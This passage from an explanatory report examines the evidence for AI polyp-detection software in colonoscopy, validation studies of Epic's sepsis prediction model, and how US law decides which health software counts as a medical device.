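The FDA also had evidence from a randomised trial, which it did not have for the first stroke alert. Six endoscopists at three Italian hospitals examined 700 patients, half of them with the software. The main analysis covered the 263 patients at low risk of cancer. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 55.1% of those examined with the software and 42.0% of those examined without it. The confidence interval for this 13-point difference reached almost to zero. They found advanced adenomas, which are large or have other features that raise the risk of cancer, in 7.4% of patients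 with the software and 4.7% without it. These percentages represent about ten and six patients, too few to support a conclusion.

The trial did measure one possible harm, the removal of growths that weren't clinically significant. With the software, 62.1% of the growths that endoscopists removed were clinically significant, compared with 65.2% without it. The researchers had planned to accept a drop of up to 15 percentage points, and the confidence interval extended to a drop of 14.3, so the software narrowly met that limit. They saw no additional bleeding or perforation that required another endoscopy or a hospital stay.

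The FDA wrote that better detection "might suggest a reduction in cancer risk", but that further trials would need to confirm this. It also listed overreliance during long-term use as an uncertainty, which it addressed with a warning on the label and a usability assessment. For GI Genius, the assessment was a 19-item questionnaire. It asked users whether the markers were visible and fast, which can't show whether an endoscopist looks less carefully after months with the software.

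As with stroke alerts, the FDA reasoned that software that only assists the doctor was unlikely to leave any group of patients worse off than under standard care. This reasoning holds only if endoscopists keep inspecting the colon as carefully as before.

Cosmo has since updated the product several times. Innolitics reports an AUROC of 0.826 for one later version, compared with 0.796 for the version before it. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a newer version through the 510(k) route. Comparisons with earlier devices still measure detection and don't test whether the product affects cancer.

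### What the trials found

The fullest summary of the trials is *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. It covers 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients.

| Finding | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
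| At least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| At least one advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Polyps of a type that does not lead to cancer | 28.8% | 34.0% |

Endoscopists using the software found an adenoma in eight more patients per 100 and an advanced growth in about one more. The increase in advanced growths shown in the table is statistically significant, but it includes some growths that are not adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination rose from 0.12 to 0.13, which is not a statistically significant increase.

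The software catches growths that endoscopists overlook. In six studies with 2,018 patients, it reduced the share of adenomas missed from 35% to 16%. However, Bretthauer and colleagues judge the evidence on the detection rate to be of low certainty, because many of the trials had a serious risk of bias and some unfavourable results may not have been published.

The gain can be much smaller in everyday practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) compared 12,214 routine procedures that used the software with 5,390 that did not. The adenoma detection rate was 29.5% with the software and 27.3% without it, and advanced adenomas were not found more often with it.

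People who have had a positive stool test are more likely to have advanced growths, so they should have the most to gain from detection software. In *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), Puig and Pellisé discuss two randomised trials in this group, one with more than 1,000 patients. The software did not increase detection of advanced growths in either trial, though it increased detection of small ones in both. Puig and Pellisé suggest a ceiling effect, since the endoscopists were already finding most of the growths that mattered.

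It is also unclear which doctors benefit. Zhang and colleagues describe a Danish trial of GI Genius with 795 patients, in which detection rose from 47.3% to 59.9% among experienced endoscopists but did not rise significantly among the others. In Norway, however, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found that only the less experienced endoscopists improved.

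Detection remains the usual measure. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies product by product, with the adenoma detection rate and diagnostic accuracy as its key outcomes.

### Cancers avoided and extra colonoscopies

No trial had counted cancers, so guideline panels used a model. In *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (2025), Hassan, Repici and colleagues simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. They raised endoscopists' detection rates in the model by about as much as AI had raised them in the trials, then used the known link between detection rates and later cancer to estimate how many cancers this would prevent. They assumed that everyone attended screening and every follow-up examination.

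The modelled benefit therefore depends on the link still holding when software finds the extra adenomas. If most of them are tiny and harmless, the model overestimates the benefit. Hassan and colleagues note that the results were sensitive to the assumed effects of screening and of the software.

The European statement gives these results per 10,000 people over ten years:

| Outcome | Without software | With software | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
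|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

The extra surveillance is much more certain than the reduction in cancer. On the central estimates, about 58 extra people enter surveillance for each cancer avoided (635 divided by 11), and about 318 for each death avoided. At the favourable end of the interval for cancer, the number per cancer avoided falls to 18. At the other end there is no benefit, so the ratio is meaningless.

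The trade-off also depends on who has the colonoscopy. For people examined after a positive stool test, the model estimated 5 fewer cancers and 82 more people under surveillance per 10,000, or about 16 extra people per cancer avoided. More than half of this group would need follow-up anyway, so the software adds fewer new patients. The interval around the cancer estimate again includes the possibility of no benefit.

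Much of the burden comes from overdiagnosis, or finding growths that would never have harmed the patient. Nobody can tell at the time which growths these are, so the endoscopist removes the polyp, and the patient may worry and need more colonoscopies. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2026) cites an estimate that endoscopists have to remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one cancer.

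Some of this burden might be avoidable. How often patients return depends on follow-up guidelines, and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) has suggested reassessing the intervals between colonoscopies now that software finds more polyps. Longer intervals for people with only tiny adenomas might keep some of the benefit with fewer repeat examinations.

### One body of evidence, three recommendations

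In 2025 three panels considered much the same evidence and came to different conclusions. A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). The European society voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour. The American association made no recommendation either way (AGA, *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*).

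The panels drew on shared evidence. According to The Hospitalist, the American and BMJ panels collaborated on the evidence review. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American guideline, is also an author of the BMJ one. The European panel used the BMJ project's evidence tables.

They differed mainly over how to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against a likely burden. The European society gave its panel members two written positions to vote on. The one in favour put more value on the chance of avoiding cancer and death, and the one against put more value on sparing patients extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. For one person, the model's central estimates mean about a 0.11% chance of avoiding cancer over ten years and about a 6.4% chance of extra follow-up. A person could reasonably accept or refuse that exchange, depending on how much they dread cancer and how much they dread colonoscopies.

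Both panels also made claims about what "most well-informed patients" would want, but the evidence for these claims was poor. Bretthauer and colleagues report that the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software, so both panels had to infer those preferences. More general research showed that patients value lower mortality but worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent surveillance. These findings could support either position.

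The American panel accepted that the adenoma detection rate is an important substitute for long-term outcomes, but it wanted better evidence on cancer and deaths before making a recommendation. It also expected the software to improve. The BMJ panel considered colonoscopy for any reason, including symptoms, while the European recommendation covers only screening and surveillance. The BMJ panel took an individual patient's perspective and left costs and resources for a later update.

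The recommendations for and against AI polyp-detection tools differ less than they seem to, because a weak recommendation means that patients and doctors may reasonably choose differently. Meanwhile, ASGBI's *The AI in the room* reports that NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, conditionally recommended five of the tools in November 2025, including GI Genius.

### Whether endoscopists lose skill

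None of the modelled figures account for deskilling, the loss of unaided skill in people who work with an automated aid. The main evidence for it is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists did without AI, 795 before their hospitals introduced it and 648 afterwards. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

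HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall. In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. If each point of detection affects cancer risk as much as Zhang and colleagues suggest, a six-point fall would mean roughly 20% more cancers after unaided colonoscopies.

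Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance was partly responsible. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study that points to a plausible mechanism. Endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on, which might mean that they search less actively. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

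The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues is larger and prospective, meaning the researchers planned it before collecting the data. Each of 13 endoscopists worked without GI Genius, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were less experienced. Unaided detection did not change significantly in either group.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
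| Procedures | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, about a third with the software |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | While endoscopists still used AI for other patients | After removal of the software |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before and after | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

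Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues consider it possible that endoscopists look less carefully while they're used to having the software, then recover once it's gone. The Polish design is more relevant to a hospital that keeps the software but sometimes has to work without it, for example during a breakdown. The Norwegian design shows what might happen if the hospital stopped using it.

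The Norwegian measure could also have missed a decline in endoscopists' skill, because it excluded polyps under 5 mm. Software mostly helps with tiny adenomas, so endoscopists might first become worse at finding those. Excluding small polyps focuses the measure on the ones that matter more, but endoscopists judged size by eye, and the measure did not require laboratory confirmation that a polyp was an adenoma.

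The study was also too small to rule out a modest loss. The researchers planned it to detect a five-point change, which required at least 688 procedures per phase in each group. The less experienced endoscopists did only 476 in the last phase, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer. The experienced group did 1,045, and their odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a lasting fall as steep as the Polish one, which had an odds ratio of 0.69, but not a drop from 28% to about 23%.

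For the less experienced endoscopists, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found that unaided detection did not decline.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is plausible and worth monitoring, but the case for it depends heavily on one before-and-after study. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly concludes that research on doctors' reliance on AI has not established how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

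### What a test of detection could have shown

A detection trial can show whether endoscopists find more adenomas, remove more harmless polyps or take longer. The 44 trials measured all three, and the extra time was about half a minute per patient. A developer could also have used detection results to roughly estimate the extra surveillance before release, without another trial, because follow-up guidelines depend on what the endoscopist finds.

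The Italian trial of GI Genius could not show whether the software caused deskilling, because the same six endoscopists did both the aided and the unaided examinations. If using the software had made them less careful without it, their unaided detection rate would have fallen, widening the gap between the groups and making the software look better. There is no evidence that this happened, but to check, researchers would need to know how well each endoscopist did before using the software.

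Testing for overreliance would be far cheaper than counting cancers, since hospitals already record detection rates. The FDA named overreliance as an uncertainty in 2021, but the harm went unmeasured until the Polish figures appeared four years later, even though a test was feasible.

Measuring the effect on cancer and deaths requires a much larger study. The Polish hospitals are part of one called ACCEPT, and Puig and Pellisé say that such large studies will be essential for learning whether better detection reduces both. ACCEPT could provide a count of actual cancers to replace the model's assumed link between detection and cancer.

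## Hospital sepsis alerts: how the definition of a case changes the score

No single test confirms sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, so anyone who builds or tests a sepsis alert has to decide what counts as a case and when it started. These decisions help explain why reported AUROCs for two versions of one product, the Epic Sepsis Model, range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94.

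### A label taken from treatment

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and each hour of delay in treating it is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Its early signs are vague, so doctors can't easily tell which patients with an infection will become dangerously ill. Hospitals also have an administrative reason to want help identifying these patients, because federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

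Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model. The model is a formula that gives a fixed weight to each of about 50 pieces of information in a patient's record, such as vital signs and test results, and produces a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

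To train the model, Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis. It dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who later tested the model, described its target as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Billing codes are a convenient proxy because hospitals already have them, but hospitals and departments bill differently, and a case that doctors missed may have no code.

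The model's inputs made the problem worse because they included antibiotic orders. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the score could rise after a doctor had recognised the danger. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. A model with this flaw can look accurate on old records without giving doctors any new information.

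In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that in Epic's initial analysis, the model had identified about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS, an older checklist of signs of inflammation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it adequately. They also could not assume that the FDA had reviewed a tool like this, because US device law exempts some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient.

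### Two tests at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They defined sepsis with public health surveillance criteria, and with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

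Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

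Doctors were not relying on the software alone, which makes the missed cases less alarming. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the software missed still got antibiotics in time. Neither the software nor the staff promptly caught the remaining patients, roughly 680 people.

Epic disputed the study. Singh said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and did not accuse the company of a calculation error. But the definitions are not equally useful to a hospital, because an alert's accuracy after doctors have acted is largely irrelevant if it is meant to help them act sooner.

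Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
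| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last two rows differ because clinicians usually acted before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance in the blood that can rise in sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

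Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The record contains less information early in a stay, so early prediction is harder for any model.

Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score, which may also have lowered the figure. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, so the model had few scores for them before that point, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) point out that longer stays tend to produce higher peaks by chance alone. Still, Epic's model lost more (0.15) than the simple one (0.09), which suggests that reliance on doctors' orders was part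 of the problem.

### What version 2 changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). In corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic addressed several of the criticisms. It now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. It also replaced the fixed-weight formula with a collection of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

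The new label is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The version that a computer can apply to records has two criteria. The patient must have a suspected infection, meaning that clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. Around the same time, the patient's score on SOFA, a scale of organ function, must worsen by at least two points.

This is a better label than a billing code, but it still depends on what doctors do. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, nobody orders the culture or the antibiotics, and the patient counts as a non-case. An alert on that patient would count as false, even though alerts on missed cases could be the most valuable.

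The official onset time is also open to question. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning two hours before the official onset might therefore come five hours after many doctors would have begun treatment.

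Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using it in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 still used version 1. Harris Health in Houston first switched on version 1 in December 2022, after Epic had released version 2. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the results in Harris Health's two emergency departments. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after onset about half the time, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

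### Version 2 in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the new model. It covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems that had each tuned the model to their own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

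| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis encounters excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

In the Michigan column, the model has a respectable AUROC, but most of its alerts are false. Of every 1,000 encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them (60%). Its specificity is 83%, so it also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Of the 188 flagged encounters, 25 (13%) involve sepsis.

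The 60% sensitivity also depends on which patients the test excludes. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available, because the scores varied too much in its own testing. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30.1% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan. Counting those encounters as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 42% (60% of the remaining 69.9%). Wong and colleagues do not report the 42% figure, which is calculated here from their percentages.

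Both figures are correct, but the 60% covers only patients the model had a chance to score, while the 42% covers everyone with sepsis. Counting the excluded patients as failures is harsh, since some probably arrived so ill that doctors needed no alert. But a hospital that sees only the 60% could overestimate how many of its patients the software covers. The share of cases excluded also depends on how quickly a hospital takes and processes blood, which may be why it was three times as large at Michigan as at Emory.

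The mix of patients also affects the score. At MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, half of all encounters lasted less than about five hours. Many emergency patients go home quickly and are easy to rank below someone with sepsis, so they raise the AUROC much as images without tubes did in the chest X-ray test. In a separate study of version 2 in Massachusetts, described below, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Version 1 also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

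It would therefore be misleading to treat the gap between version 2's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and version 1's 0.63 from 2021 as progress. Wong and colleagues made the fair comparison by running both models on the same patients. In that test, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold.

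Version 2's performance also dropped less when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC fell by about 0.02 at most sites, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that Epic made the model less dependent on doctors' suspicions, but it can't show how well the model performs on cases that doctors never recognised.

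### Scoring patients or scoring alerts

The figures in the table treat each encounter as one unit. A sepsis case counts as detected if the model's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, however many times it crosses. But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median Michigan encounter had 93 scores. Researchers can instead judge each score separately by checking whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

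With a limit of four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The AUROC was also lower, at 0.75 to 0.86.

These figures are harsh because a warning five hours ahead counts as a false alarm. If an alert counts as correct when sepsis develops at any later point in the hospital stay, 13% to 26% of alerts are correct, but the AUROC drops further, to between 0.72 and 0.83. More alerts are correct because sepsis has longer to develop, but ranking patients by what may happen days later is harder.

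A time limit can greatly change how accurate the same alerts appear. In the Houston study, Ostermayer and colleagues found that 7.6% of version 1's alerts were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% were correct over the whole stay. The second figure includes alerts that came after sepsis had already begun, so it is a poor measure of early warning.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of scoring version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Scoring by patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for each true one, while scoring by prediction gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts.

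Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by patient is biased in the model's favour. For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which discards any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. That would normally count against the model, but patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so there was little time for a false alarm. Kamran and colleagues studied Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020, when patients without sepsis typically stayed for days, so the same kind of scoring may have counted against the model.

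Accuracy per prediction can also be calculated in different ways, and the fall to 0.62 partly reflects the method used. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Wong and colleagues pooled their predictions and used locally tuned models, and their lowest AUROC for individual predictions was 0.72.

Scoring by patient is reasonable if the hospital uses the model to put people on a watchlist. The share of individual alerts that are correct is more relevant if each alert interrupts a nurse, who is expected to act immediately.

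### Three official definitions

Changing the definition of sepsis can change the results even when the model, patients and hospitals stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals. They trained it on local Sepsis-3 cases and hid its scores from clinicians. They evaluated the same scores against three definitions that American hospitals and agencies already use.

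| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model development | Medicare's hospital quality reports | Public health surveillance |
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the best result on the next two measures. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises how often alerts are correct across all thresholds. Random guessing would give a value equal to the share of encounters with sepsis, so a definition that counts more cases has an advantage. Relative to that baseline, SEP-1 is again better, at about 13 times the baseline value compared with 8 times for Sepsis-3. A company or a critic could choose the definition and measure that suit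 their argument without reporting anything false.

The definitions differ because people designed them for different purposes. Sepsis-3 was meant to identify which patients with a suspected infection were likely to do badly, and its criteria for infection catch more cases but also more false positives. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment along with organ failure, which makes it stricter and better for tracking trends. SEP-1 uses the older inflammation criteria. A hospital that buys the software to improve its Medicare reports has reason to care about SEP-1, even if researchers prefer another definition.

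The usual reference standard is a doctor's review of each patient's notes. Nobody could do that for nearly 200,000 encounters, so Dutta and colleagues used automated labels and reviewed 35 records to check them. Scale is the main defence of a definition that a computer can apply. Such a definition is imperfect, but it made possible the large independent tests that exposed the faults in version 1.

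The Massachusetts study also gives mixed evidence about early prediction. The model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. That drop is hard to dismiss because a lactate test was the first sign of clinicians' concern in almost half of the sepsis cases in the earlier Michigan study.

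### The cost of false alerts

An AUROC doesn't depend on how many alerts a hospital receives, although that number determines how much work the software creates. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, version 2 would have flagged 21.2% of the encounters in the Massachusetts study, or about 250 a day across nine hospitals over 168 days. About 29 of those 250 would have involved sepsis. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct.

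Each false alert takes a clinician's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Frequent false alerts also cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention. Karin Molander, an emergency doctor who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that many older warning systems have such high false-alert rates that clinicians are "turning off that alert without even acknowledging it". If clinicians ignore correct alerts too, the model's sensitivity on stored records no longer shows how much it helps patients.

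Alert numbers can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared version 1's alerts in the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, because cancelled operations had left them with a sicker group. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

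That study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a hospital that is short of nurses, and a validation completed in 2019 would not have shown this problem.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones on a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms were blocking later alerts that would have been correct. The settings a hospital chooses to protect its staff can therefore undo much of the accuracy measured in validation, and testing the model without those settings would not reveal the loss.

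### Whether patients do better

An alert with low accuracy may still be useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the best evidence for version 1, a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at MetroHealth. With the alert, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 without it, and patients had 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks, compared with 22.5. MetroHealth credited the early warning system, but the alert also notified a pharmacist, who may have contributed as much to the gain as the prediction did.

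Results for other products are mixed. In a Thai hospital that randomised groups of patients, an alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports a trial by Scott and colleagues that switched on alerts for septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, at different sites in random order. Early treatment rates were almost identical with the alerts (39.0%) and without them (38.9%), and patients received antibiotics no sooner.

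Claims about deaths mostly rest on weaker comparisons. The best known concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But nobody randomised the responses, and clinicians who respond quickly may give better care in other ways or may have clearer cases.

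Cull and colleagues' before-and-after study of Epic's model found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider this finding open to serious bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign to improve sepsis care can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Adding these patients, who would have survived anyway, lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. The definition of a case can therefore distort a study of deaths as well as a test of accuracy.

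Neither Wong and colleagues' four-system study nor the Massachusetts one measured whether version 2 saves lives. A trial could measure this. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports a trial of a different alert, which researchers switched on in random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days, and mortality was lower with the alert. The alert used quick SOFA, a short bedside checklist that predicts sepsis less accurately than version 2 does. An alert's effect on patients may therefore depend less on a high AUROC than on what staff do when it arrives.

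## Health software described as wellness, documentation or decision support

Makers of stroke alerts and polyp detectors had to show the FDA some evidence because their products are medical devices. If software falls outside the legal definition of a device, its maker can sell it without showing the agency anything. How a company describes its software can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company reviews its tests.

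### What US law leaves outside the device definition

Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes five kinds of software function:

- administration, such as billing and scheduling
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease
- keeping electronic patient records
- storing, transferring and displaying test results or data from devices, without interpreting them
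- some clinical decision support

The law applies to individual functions, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The government can bring an excluded function back under device rules, after notice and a comment period, if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Decision support software has to pass four tests to be exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads them, though the guidance isn't legally binding:

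1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements from a sensor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

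Stroke alerts fail the first test because they analyse a scan. A sepsis alert that uses a patient's record might pass that test but would probably fail the fourth. The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can pass the fourth test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

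Whether software counts as a device can depend on small differences in its input and on who uses it. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third test and is also a device, although the FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce its rules.

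The fourth test comes closest to a requirement for evidence. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data behind the software, the results of any validation studies, and any groups of patients for whom its performance is unknown. The doctor then has to judge that evidence, whereas for a stroke alert, FDA reviewers judge it before the product goes on sale.

### Software that gives a single recommendation

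On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products, and it reissued the decision support document on 29 January. To be exempt under the 2022 version of that document, software had to offer doctors a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption.

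The agency gives examples of software that it will leave alone, and of changes that would bring each product back under its oversight.

| Software the FDA will leave alone | Version it will still oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
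| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
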